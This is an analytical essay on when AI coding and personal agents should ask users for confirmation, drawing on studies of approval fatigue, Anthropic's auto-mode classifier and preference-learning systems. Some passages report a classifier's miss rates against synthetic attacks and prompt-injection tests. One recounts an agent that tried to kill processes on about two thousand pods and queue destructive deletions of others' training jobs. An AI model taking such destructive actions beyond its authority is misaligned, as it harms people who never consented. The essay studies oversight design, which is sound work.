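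The design probably affected what people approved, but the experiment can't show which feature was responsible, because the designs differed in the number, timing and selection of requests and in who wrote the rules. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel they have already protected themselves. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so asking whether they felt in control wouldn't have revealed the difference in approvals.

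### Do users change with experience?

Sessions in Yan's experiment averaged eleven minutes, which is too short to show how preferences develop. The best-known figures on longer use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

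Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust and a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a user may come to want far fewer confirmation requests but almost as much control as before. An agent that tracked only how often the user wants to be asked would wrongly conclude that the user had lost interest in supervising.

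But the curves compare groups of users at different stages, and they could rise even if no individual changed. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always choose auto-approval and 80 never do. If all 20 of the first group but only 30 of the second reach their 750th session, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40%.

Anthropic's auto-approval curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, 152 days later. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. The right-hand end of the curve therefore describes very heavy users, who may well have differed from other users on their first day.

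Changes in the work could also produce the rise. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input and so more interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. A user who auto-approves data analysis but not repairs to a live product would seem to become more trusting just because their work had shifted toward analysis.

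The same study shows how much of an apparent difference between people can come from circumstances. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices, a difference of about 140%. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the AI model, the difference fell to about 41%, or 9% for each of the four steps from novice to expert. These figures are for actions per prompt, not approvals, but differences in auto-approval rates could shrink in the same way.

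Two further explanations are product defaults and improvements in the agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed the setting, so some new users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but not yet found the setting. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who need to correct an agent less often may want fewer check-ins without having become more tolerant of mistakes.

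Following individual users would separate most of these explanations. Anthropic could examine the first 50 sessions of people who reached 750. If they used auto-approval 40% of the time from the beginning, the curve reflects which users stayed. If they began at 20%, they changed, and comparing similar tasks before and after would help show why. This is feasible because Claude Code's records can link a user's sessions over time. The later study's sample is less suitable because its 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each.

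### Why an approval is a poor measure of preference

A deployed agent would mostly have to learn a user's preference from clicks, but people can click "approve" without reading the request. Approval fatigue makes this more likely as requests accumulate, so even the 97% approval rate that Anthropic has recorded for single commands in Claude Code is weak evidence of what users want.

The problem is older than AI agents, and Hossain and colleagues cite two studies from when people mainly met such requests in web browsers and installation screens. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), a field experiment, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs by habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a large field study of browser security warnings, found that how well the warnings work depends strongly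 on their design. So people learn to click through, but how readily they do so depends on what is on the screen.

Yan's results show no clear sign of fatigue. The participants who received the most requests, 18 each, approved the smallest share of overreach, and they approved no more often in the evening than in the afternoon. But the actions differed between afternoon and evening, and 18 requests in a few minutes are very different from hundreds over several months. A better test would ask the same person to approve the same unwanted action early and late in a long series of requests.

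The 80-person experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. Between the conventional prompt (first row) and the best display (last row), it had two intermediate versions:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Workload score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 31.6 |
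| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 43.0 |

More information seems to have made a large difference, but it is less certain that stating the consequence adds anything to a log containing the same facts. After adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved seven out of 30 with each display.

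All the unsafe requests broke a restriction stated in the scenario, so these approvals were mostly mistakes. An agent that learned from the first group's clicks would infer that people don't mind raw invoices leaving the company, and it would be wrong about many of them. It would also infer that the first group is more permissive than the fourth, even though the two groups may want the same things.

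The same figures show that an agent could infer much more from a refusal than from an approval. With either display, participants were more than five times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a legitimate one. With the short description, they were only 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one, so an approval was weak evidence that the action was acceptable. With the consequence display, that ratio was 3.5. If a user approves everything without reading, the ratio is 1, and the agent learns nothing from any number of approvals.

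## Can one check-in policy be right for everyone?

If clicks reveal so little about what a user wants, a company might reasonably stop fitting its agent to each person and choose one policy for everyone. Whether that policy could be right depends on what "right" means. It could mean that the policy serves users best on average, that it serves no user badly even if the average is worse, or that it gives everyone the check-ins they want, even people like Maria, who wants to see rides she will certainly approve.

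One policy can always suit everyone, in a trivial sense, if it takes the user as an input. For example, "Ask when the chance of an objection is above this user's asking threshold" is a single rule, but it gives user A 30 check-ins and user B two. The harder question is whether a policy based only on the action and the situation can suit everyone.

### What A and B lose by sharing

In the earlier example, a check-in costs A half a minute and B five minutes, an unwanted action costs A 60 minutes and B 20, and when asked, A catches 90% of unwanted actions and B 50%. With these figures, the formulas for going ahead and asking give each action the following expected cost, in minutes:

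| Actions | Chance of an objection | A: go ahead | A: ask | B: go ahead | B: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 5.02 |
| 20 | 3% | 1.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 5.30 |
| 8 | 20% | 12.00 | 1.70 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 36.00 | 4.10 | 12.00 | 11.00 |

A's and B's best policies differ only on the 28 actions at 3% and 20%, where A wants check-ins and B doesn't. Under A's policy, B loses an extra 4.7 minutes on each of the 20 actions at 3% and 3 minutes on each of the 8 actions at 20%, for a total of 118 minutes over the 100 actions. Under B's policy, A loses an extra 1.12 minutes on each action at 3% and 10.3 minutes on each action at 20%, for a total of about 105 minutes.

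A compromise that asks only at 20% and above does much better. B loses 8 × 3 = 24 minutes, and A loses 20 × 1.12, or about 22 minutes. The compromise works because most of B's loss came from needless requests about the twenty fairly safe actions, while most of A's loss came from the eight riskier ones.

However, the compromise takes the least time on average of these three policies only if people like A make up between about 23% and 81% of users. If nine users in ten are like B, B's policy takes the least time, averaging 77 minutes per user against 90 for the compromise, but everyone like A loses 105 minutes. A company that cared most about its worst-served users would keep the compromise, because nobody loses more than 24 minutes under it.

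### A limit on any fixed rule

No fixed rule can give everyone what they want if they want different things. Suppose a share *q* of users want a check-in before a certain action and the rest don't. If the agent always asks, it goes against the wishes of a share 1 − *q*, and if it never asks, it goes against the wishes of a share *q*. Even the better of these two rules fails the smaller group. Asking at random does no better, because if the agent asks with probability *x*, the expected share of users who don't get what they want is *q*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *q*)*x*. This is a straight line in *x*, so it is lowest at one of its ends, where the agent either never asks or always asks.

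In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before critical or security-sensitive changes. If the other 35% would rather not have one, any fixed rule for such changes will be wrong for at least 35% of them.

A single rule can often suit more users if it describes the action more precisely. Suppose half of users want a check-in before deletions and half don't, only because they picture different files. For a file with a backup, 10% want a check-in, and for a file without one, 90% do. A rule that treats all deletions alike would go against the stated preference of half the users. A rule that requires a check-in only when there is no backup would mismatch just 10%, without using any information about the user. The disagreement that remains after a full description of the situation is the real argument for treating users individually. The size of each mismatch also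 matters, since an unwanted request that takes two seconds does much less harm than losing someone else's database.

### Anthropic's case for one default

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to choose one policy for many people. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans were to start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of most user approvals. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

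Anthropic argues that manual approval protects people much less than it appears to. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many have found ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks. If the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review, even an imperfect classifier is an improvement.

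The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. That figure may overstate how often they object, because the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", with room to tell the agent what to change. Some rejections are therefore probably requests for revisions. Still, users may consider a few requests about plans more carefully than hundreds about commands, which would favour a common policy of asking rarely, and about plans rather than commands.

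Anthropic also tested how well people review commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding their reviews to the classifier's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

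Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but testers approved about 83% even early on, so most of the failures must have another cause. The testers worked in a study environment with no project of their own at risk, and people would probably read more carefully when guarding their own code. Dangerous commands were also rare. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were bad, and participants with a conventional prompt refused 45% of those.

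The 13.6% catch rate is an average across testers. It would arise if every tester had a 13.6% chance of catching any dangerous command, or if about one in seven would catch all of them and the rest none. If a classifier that catches 89% took over the review, hardly anyone would be worse off in the first case, but a minority of excellent reviewers would be in the second. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases.

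The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade any harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, auto mode would have had more harmful sessions overall if the safety systems flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

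Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base), but it doesn't say that users were randomly assigned to the mode. Developers who already produced more may have adopted auto mode first, or the mode may have led people to submit more, smaller changes. Some increase in output is plausible because the classifier removes waiting, but the 25% figure isn't a reliable estimate of that increase.

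Outside firms did some of the security testing. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, which hides instructions in text an agent reads in order to hijack it. None of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so this test provides little evidence about the classifier.

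Anthropic ran or arranged all of these tests, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. But it is also the default inside the company, which makes this weaker evidence of what staff would choose for themselves.

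### Could a good reviewer suit both A and B?

A classifier that stops unwanted actions when the agent doesn't ask could make the differences between users matter less. With no check of any kind, A would lose about 212 minutes to unwanted actions over the 100 actions, and B about 71. Suppose a classifier stops a share *s* of them without taking any of the user's time. A would then lose 212 × (1 − *s*) minutes, which is less than the 44 minutes A loses under A's own best policy if *s* is above 79%. B loses 69 minutes under B's own best policy, so B gains if *s* is above 3%. A classifier that stopped 90% of unwanted actions would serve both users better than their own best policies, without using any information about either.

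When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, the classifier performed close to A's break-even point in the company's tests. It caught about 83% of the 52 real cases of overreach Anthropic had collected, though with so few cases the true share could be between about 70% and 91%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, and after a block the agent usually finds another way to continue. Anthropic accepts that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

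Also, the classifier mainly checks for actions that are destructive, reach outside trusted systems or exceed what the user authorised. It is unlikely to stop other things A might object to, such as an overpriced ride that Maria asked the agent to book or a clumsy sentence in Tom's email to his hotel. For objections like these, *s* could be close to zero, and A would still want check-ins.

Anthropic's evidence therefore supports a shared default more than a single policy for everyone. Many people never choose a mode, and a default that catches 89% of dangerous commands probably protects them better than their own review of the prompts would. People who review carefully can choose manual approval, and those who had already set a default keep it.

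### Asking only when there is a risk

A single policy for all users can also ask them only about decisions that seem risky. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested such a policy with 450 people. Participants provided real personal information and marked what they didn't want others to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat about a work update or a family trip.

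The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of check-in policy and information access. The agent asked before every message, never asked, or asked only when a separate model detected potentially sensitive information. It could access all of the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none.

Participants whose agent asked only about detected risks reported less privacy concern and more trust than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer decisions to make. An agent that never asked did not differ significantly from one that always asked in concern, trust or willingness to use it. The detector applied the same criteria to every participant's messages, without using anyone's own list of private information. So a policy that wasn't tailored to individual users did better, on average, than always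 asking or never asking.

The evidence that people also protected their privacy better is weak. When the agent had full access to their information, 68% of people recognised that it had revealed something sensitive if it asked them selectively, compared with 62% if they approved every message and 58% if it never asked. Each figure is based on about 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% is about three people and could easily be chance.

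The agents wrote only about five messages per participant, too few to cause much approval fatigue. People may notice a request more if it appears only when something might be wrong. But they may also relax when no request appears, and the detector missed 61 messages containing sensitive information while raising only three false alarms. Participants who experienced a missed warning reported lower trust.

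Since each person used only one version, nobody knows how many would have preferred to approve every message. Zhang and colleagues suggest tailoring an agent's autonomy to the user, partly because people who knew more about AI reported more trust and people with a stronger sense of personal agency reported less concern about privacy. But these findings describe how people rated agents in general. Tailoring makes sense only if some people do better with one policy and others with a different one.

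### The case for treating users individually

Researchers had linked privacy decisions to the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. In *The myth of the average user* (2015), Serge Egelman and Eyal Peer found that these traits predict privacy attitudes only weakly and that other well-studied psychological differences predict them much better. They proposed matching computer security measures to those differences instead of designing for an average person.

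Two later studies, both involving Egelman, Peer or their collaborators, tested the idea with mixed results. In *Personalized Security Messaging* (2017), Malkin, Mathur and colleagues showed simulated browser warnings to 1,276 people who believed they were reviewing websites. Each warning included a message designed for a certain style of decision-making, such as a statistic for people who weigh the evidence or an expert's advice for people who rely on others. The statistic initially seemed to work better for its intended audience, but the effect didn't appear in a follow-up experiment, and most of the other predicted effects never appeared.

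Peer, Egelman and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge me right*, had more success with passwords. They measured how people with different decision styles responded to several kinds of advice. They then used the results to choose whether each new participant in the personalised group saw a bar showing the password's strength or an estimate of how long it would take to crack. The median password in this group would take about four times as long to crack as the median in a group shown one of the two at random. Personalisation also beat giving everyone the better of the two (*p* = 0.02), although their model had predicted that this one would be best for 85% of people.

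The difference between the studies suggests that a company should measure how people respond before tailoring anything, because guesses based on personality descriptions can fail. In both studies, the researchers had already chosen the goal, and they personalised how they tried to persuade people to heed a warning or strengthen a password. The studies are therefore better evidence for varying the wording of a confirmation request than for varying how often an agent makes one.

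In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model an AI system that has to guess a user's preferences on *n* details of a task and can ask about *k* of them first. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, and each user may differ from their group on some details. If the system guesses *B* details wrong, the user's utility is *n* − *k* − *B*, so in the basic model each question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does.

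Suppose there are six details, 90% of users belong to one group, and everyone fully shares their group's tastes. If the system asks nothing and guesses what the majority wants, users in the majority get a utility of 6 and the rest get 0, for an average of 5.4. Asking one question would reveal the user's group and give everyone 5. A system that maximises the average therefore asks nothing and gets every detail wrong for the minority. Under these assumptions, asking raises the average only if there are more than ten details.

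To give more weight to badly served users, Park and colleagues average *U*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where *U* is a user's utility and γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as γ grows, the worst-off users matter more. They applied this measure to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four at γ = 0, nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. Even for a company with perfect data about its users, the right number of questions therefore depends on which meaning of "right" it adopts.

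However, more concern for the worst-off doesn't always mean asking more questions. In the basic model, asking about every detail leaves everyone with a utility of zero, and if there is any variation within the groups, a sufficiently extreme aversion to inequality favours asking nothing. Park and colleagues also assume that answering is equally burdensome for everyone. If the worst-served users are people like B, who lose five minutes to each interruption, protecting them means asking less. The model covers only clarifying questions, so the results may not apply to confirmation requests.

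### Where the user's preference should not decide

In the cases so far, a bad check-in policy harms only the user. In three other kinds of case, it harms or may harm other people, or the user's general preference is a poor guide.

First, an irreversible action can make a check-in worthwhile even for B. B's threshold of 50% assumed good backups, which limited the loss to 20 minutes. If the agent proposes to delete the backups themselves, the loss might be 40 hours, and B's threshold falls to 5/(0.5 × 2,400), or about 0.4%. B should therefore want a check-in here, and an agent that applied B's usual threshold would misread B's preference. But if B has considered the risk and would still rather lose the backups than answer the question, irreversibility alone is a weak reason to overrule B about B's own files. It is a better reason to require that B turn off this check-in specifically, not just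 by accepting a general setting.

Harm to other people is a stronger reason, because the asking threshold counts only the user's loss. Suppose an unwanted action would take up 20 minutes of B's time and 200 minutes of B's colleagues' time. Counting everyone's loss lowers the threshold for asking B from 50% to 5/(0.5 × 220), or about 4.5%. If the chance that an action is unwanted falls between these two figures, B would rather not be asked, but B and the colleagues as a group would be better off if the agent asked.

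In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on shared computers). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The people who depended on those jobs hadn't agreed to the agent's settings, and its user had no right to accept the risk for them. Asking the user may not be enough, since the user's approval doesn't give the agent the owners' consent. Blocking the action or asking the owners would protect them better.

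An employer can also have a legitimate claim to decide, because it owns the code and is responsible for lost data. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, administrators can turn off auto mode for a whole organisation. Organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode by default, although auto mode remains available.

Employers can use the same power to reduce check-ins. The company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employer seems to have a weaker claim to prevent an employee's check-in than to require one. If an engineer has to answer for a change to a live system, saving her time is a poor reason to stop her from seeing the change first. Claude Code leaves some room for such check-ins, because a rule that requires asking still produces a prompt in auto mode.

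### Do forced check-ins protect anyone?

A mandatory prompt may accomplish little, even where the user's preference shouldn't decide whether the agent asks. A user who didn't want the prompt may approve it unread, and the company can then say that the user agreed. At the 13.6% catch rate found among Anthropic's testers, a half-minute check-in is worthwhile only if the expected loss from going ahead is more than about 3.7 minutes (0.5/0.136). If there is a 1% chance that the action is unwanted, the loss from an unwanted action would have to be at least six hours. At the 5% catch rate that followed 50 or more prompts, it would have to be almost 17 hours.

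Deleting a company's database passes both tests, while most shell commands pass neither. The objection therefore rules out long lists of mandatory prompts, but not short ones. People also heed some warnings. Malkin and colleagues cite research in which about 90% of people heeded browser warnings about malware and phishing, compared with 30–70% for warnings about problems with a site's security certificate. They also cite evidence that frequent false alarms make people less responsive. Users could give a rare, usually justified request much more attention than Anthropic's testers gave one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

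Mandatory prompts take time to answer, and each unnecessary one may also reduce users' attention to the next. Someone who wants to add an action to the list of those requiring confirmation has to show that the protection justifies both the time and the lost attention.

### A common minimum with personal settings above it

One proposal combines the two approaches by giving everyone the same minimum protection and letting each user add check-ins above it. If the minimum requires asking only at 60%, neither A nor B loses any time, because both already want those two check-ins. With a minimum at 20%, B loses 24 minutes, and with one at 3%, B loses 118 minutes. A loses nothing in all three cases, because A can always add check-ins, so the only people who lose are those who want fewer check-ins than the minimum requires.

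A minimum benefits people who would otherwise choose badly. Suppose some users turn off every check-in. A minimum at 20% would save people like A, for whom this is a serious mistake, 146 minutes. It would make people like B 22 minutes worse off, because turning everything off is nearly right for them. The minimum would leave this group better off on average if more than about 13% of them are like A.

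That figure assumes that A still catches 90% of unwanted actions, but someone who has turned off every check-in they can may not read the ones that remain. If both kinds of user catch only 13.6%, the minimum saves each A about 18 minutes and adds about 42 minutes for each B, so people like A would have to make up more than 70% of the group for it to save time overall. The value of a minimum that consists of prompts therefore depends mainly on whether people read them.

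A minimum doesn't have to consist of prompts, though. An agent could refuse the worst actions outright, or move files to a bin instead of deleting them, and neither protection depends on the user's attention. Claude Code already combines several kinds of protection. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so the user has to run the command personally or leave the mode. Auto mode also sets aside a user's own rules if they are broad enough to let the agent run any code. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

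Users can still avoid much of this by choosing the mode that bypasses permissions. Some actions still need approval in that mode, but users can turn off even the prompt before dangerous deletion commands. This is reasonable for someone experimenting on a spare computer, but if the user has access to a hospital's records, the minimum has to apply whatever the user chooses. The hospital is better placed to set that minimum than the user or the company that sells the agent, because it is responsible for the records.

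## How can an agent learn when a particular user wants to be asked?

Even if every user gets the same minimum set of check-ins, the agent still has to find out which others each user wants. The methods differ mainly in how much data they need. A setting requires one choice from the user, while a model that learns from approvals may need hundreds of them.

### Settings and opening questions

A setting or standing rule works as soon as the user makes it, and the agent doesn't have to guess. But the user has to anticipate what the agent will do. In Yan's experiment, most people who had to write rules in advance put off the decision by choosing "ask".

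A few opening questions take less effort to answer than a page of settings. Most people couldn't put numbers on the quantities that determine their asking threshold, but they can say whether they would want to see a particular action first. One question about an action with a 20% chance of an objection would be enough to tell users A and B apart, because A wants that check-in and B doesn't. Without it, an agent could use the compromise policy from the previous section, which takes about 22 minutes of A's time or 24 minutes of B's per 100 actions. The question takes half a minute of A's time or five minutes of B's, so it saves more time than it takes well within the first hundred actions.

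Real users fall into more than two types, and their answers can be misleading. Yan's participants, for example, approved actions they had ruled out at the start. An agent can therefore reasonably start from a user's initial answers, but it has to be ready to revise what it infers from them.

### Profiles of like-minded users

Researchers working on smartphone privacy tried to learn more from a user's few answers by combining them with other people's. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Users’ Mobile App Privacy Preferences*, grouped people with similar preferences into a small number of profiles. Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Follow My Recommendations: A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, then built an assistant for Android phones around such profiles. They explain that an average user may have to configure 100 or more permissions, and that preferences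 are too diverse for good defaults. Their assistant asks the user some questions, assigns them to a profile of like-minded users, and recommends settings based on that profile.

*To Deny, or Not to Deny*, a draft of the work, describes two field studies, the first of which collected the preferences behind the recommendations from 84 Android users. Schaffhauser (2016) reports in *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings* that users adopted 79% of the recommendations. That is encouraging, but someone facing a hundred settings may accept any plausible recommendation. A single set of recommendations for everyone might also have done fairly well if people in different profiles agree about most settings.

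More detailed profiles would fit people better, but assigning them would take more questions. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes phone permission settings as already too numerous to manage and still not accurate enough. The problem is harder with agents because a phone has a fixed list of permissions, while an agent may propose an action that no one in any profile has had to decide about.

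### Predicting decisions from similar users

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested whether a model could predict which data users would let an agent share. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and kept the answers of 203. Each participant trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could give to which tool, such as a passport number to a travel booking service. The 20 questions, many of which involved several pieces of data, came from eight areas of life, including finance, travel and entertainment. In five of them, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

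Participants were fairly consistent within each area. About 85% of them either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart-home devices, compared with 49–56% for work, health and social life, and 32–44% for shopping, finance and travel. Most people were also fairly consistent between areas. For 73% of them, the share of requests they allowed had a standard deviation below 0.2 across the areas they saw.

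Preferences were also similar between people. Of the pairs who answered the same questions, 70% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the types of data. This may be largely because people allowed most requests, from 73% of those made by a tax tool to over 98% of those made by a music app. Two people who each allowed 80% of requests at random would agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Each person also answered in a single session of about 18 minutes, so the study measured whether preferences were consistent between topics but not whether they were stable over time.

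The researchers' predictor combines two methods. One is in-context learning, in which a language model reads a description of the user (age range, education, use of AI and attitudes to privacy) and a list of their past decisions, then predicts the next one. This requires no retraining, so the model can handle kinds of data it has no records about.

The other method is collaborative filtering, which is common in systems that recommend products. It starts from a mostly empty table of users' decisions, with a row for each user and a column for each request. The method gives every user and every request a list of numbers. It scores each cell by multiplying the user's list by the request's list, term by term, and adding up the results. It adjusts the lists until the scores are high where people allowed a request and low where they refused. People who made similar decisions end up with similar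 lists, so one person's decisions help fill the gaps in another's row.

The researchers combined the methods by adding the filter's predictions to the language model's instructions as extra examples. They used only confident predictions, which the filter made for 35% of requests, because including the rest made the combined model less accurate.

| Past queries available | Accuracy | Refused data that it would share | Allowed data that it would withhold |
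|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | about 82% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | about 84% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 (full history) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the two error rates and the numbers of allowed and refused requests. Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a rule that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than that rule, but it would have shared 31% of the data people refused to share, while the rule would have shared all of it. One to four past queries added 10.8 percentage points to the predictor's accuracy, and each further batch added less.

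The combined model's confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests. An agent using them would decide about 26 of every 100 requests itself, get one or two of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 74. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, but it can't handle types of data it hasn't seen.

The test also left out the answers that matter most for check-ins, those where participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. On average, participants chose this option for 55% of the data, "always share" for 34% and "never share" for 11%. The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on the two permanent answers, so it predicts whether someone would share, not whether they want to be asked. An agent that honoured every wish to be asked again and otherwise acted only on confident predictions would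 settle roughly 12% of all requests without asking (0.259 × 0.445). It would also need a way to recognise when users want to be asked again, and the study didn't test one.

The predictor was least accurate where people disagreed most, which is where an agent most needs to know the individual's preferences. It was always right about fitness goals, but almost everyone shared those, so a fixed rule would have done nearly as well. People disagreed much more about employment and payment details, and the predictor's accuracy was only 63.6% for employment and 59.1% for payment.

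A prediction can also be accurate without serving the user. When the assistant asked for data it didn't need, participants who believed the data was necessary shared it 78% of the time. An agent that predicted these decisions perfectly would repeat the mistake on the user's behalf.

### Hedwig: learning from each decision

Hedwig, a coding agent that Shukla and colleagues designed after surveying developers, learns from one person's decisions as they make them. A developer can start by writing rules in plain English. Hedwig classifies each rule as a hard constraint or as guidance, then shows the developer its interpretation for confirmation. The software around the language model enforces hard constraints, such as "Never write to files under config/prod/", regardless of the model's output. Hedwig adds guidance, such as a request to reuse existing code where possible, to the model's instructions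 when it is relevant.

When the model proposes an action, Hedwig first checks it against the hard constraints. If they don't settle the matter, Hedwig scores the action using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃

Each *x* is one of 13 features of the action, such as the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it involves security, how confident the model is, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Each *w* is a weight that determines how far the feature raises or lowers the score. In Hedwig's demonstration, the score led to one of three outcomes:

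| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Goes ahead and mentions the action only in the summary at the end |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Goes ahead and flags the action for inspection afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

After each decision by the developer, Hedwig adjusts the weights. In the standard form of this adjustment, every weight changes by *η*(*y* − score)*x*, where *y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and *η* sets the speed of learning. A refusal changes the weights a lot if the action scored 0.6 but only slightly if it scored 0.1, because the low score already predicted a refusal. Hedwig saves the weights separately for each project, so what it learns in one doesn't loosen its policy in another. A new user has no history, so the weights start from values based on artificial decisions that reflect the designers' expectations.

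The language model is not given the score, and it can also stop to ask on its own, for example when choosing between two designs. The summary counts these check-ins separately from those triggered by Hedwig's rules and scores, so a developer annoyed by the check-ins can see whether the policy is too strict or the model is often unsure.

Hedwig's weights mainly capture *p*, the chance of an objection, and don't measure how bad a mistake or an interruption would be for the developer. If the score were an accurate probability of approval, Hedwig would ask only when that probability was below the demonstration's cut-off of 20%. That is too low for both A, who wants a check-in whenever it is below about 99%, and B, who wants one whenever it is below 50%. Hedwig's other checks, including approval of plans that change several files, make it stricter in practice. A developer can also usually undo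 an edit that Hedwig flags afterwards, whereas a flag after Tom's email had gone to the hotel would come too late.

So far, Shukla and colleagues have tested the learning only on simulated developers, which the next section takes up.

### Training an agent before it meets the user

A company can also train an agent to vary its questions before it has any users. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Language models played the users. Some wanted no questions, some would answer only at the beginning, and some wanted at least three. Each attempt earned a reward with three parts:

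reward = task success + quality of the questions + fit with the user's preference

The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one the user would have had to research. It gained another 0.05 for following the user's preference, but lost 1 if it asked anything of a user who wanted no questions.

The agent learned to tell when it needed more information. Given a vague description of a software bug, it asked at least one question in every task, up from 50% of tasks before training, and it still rarely asked when the description was precise. On the vague tasks, rewarding task success alone lowered the share of sessions that followed the user's preference from 69% to 57%, whereas the full reward raised it to 89%.

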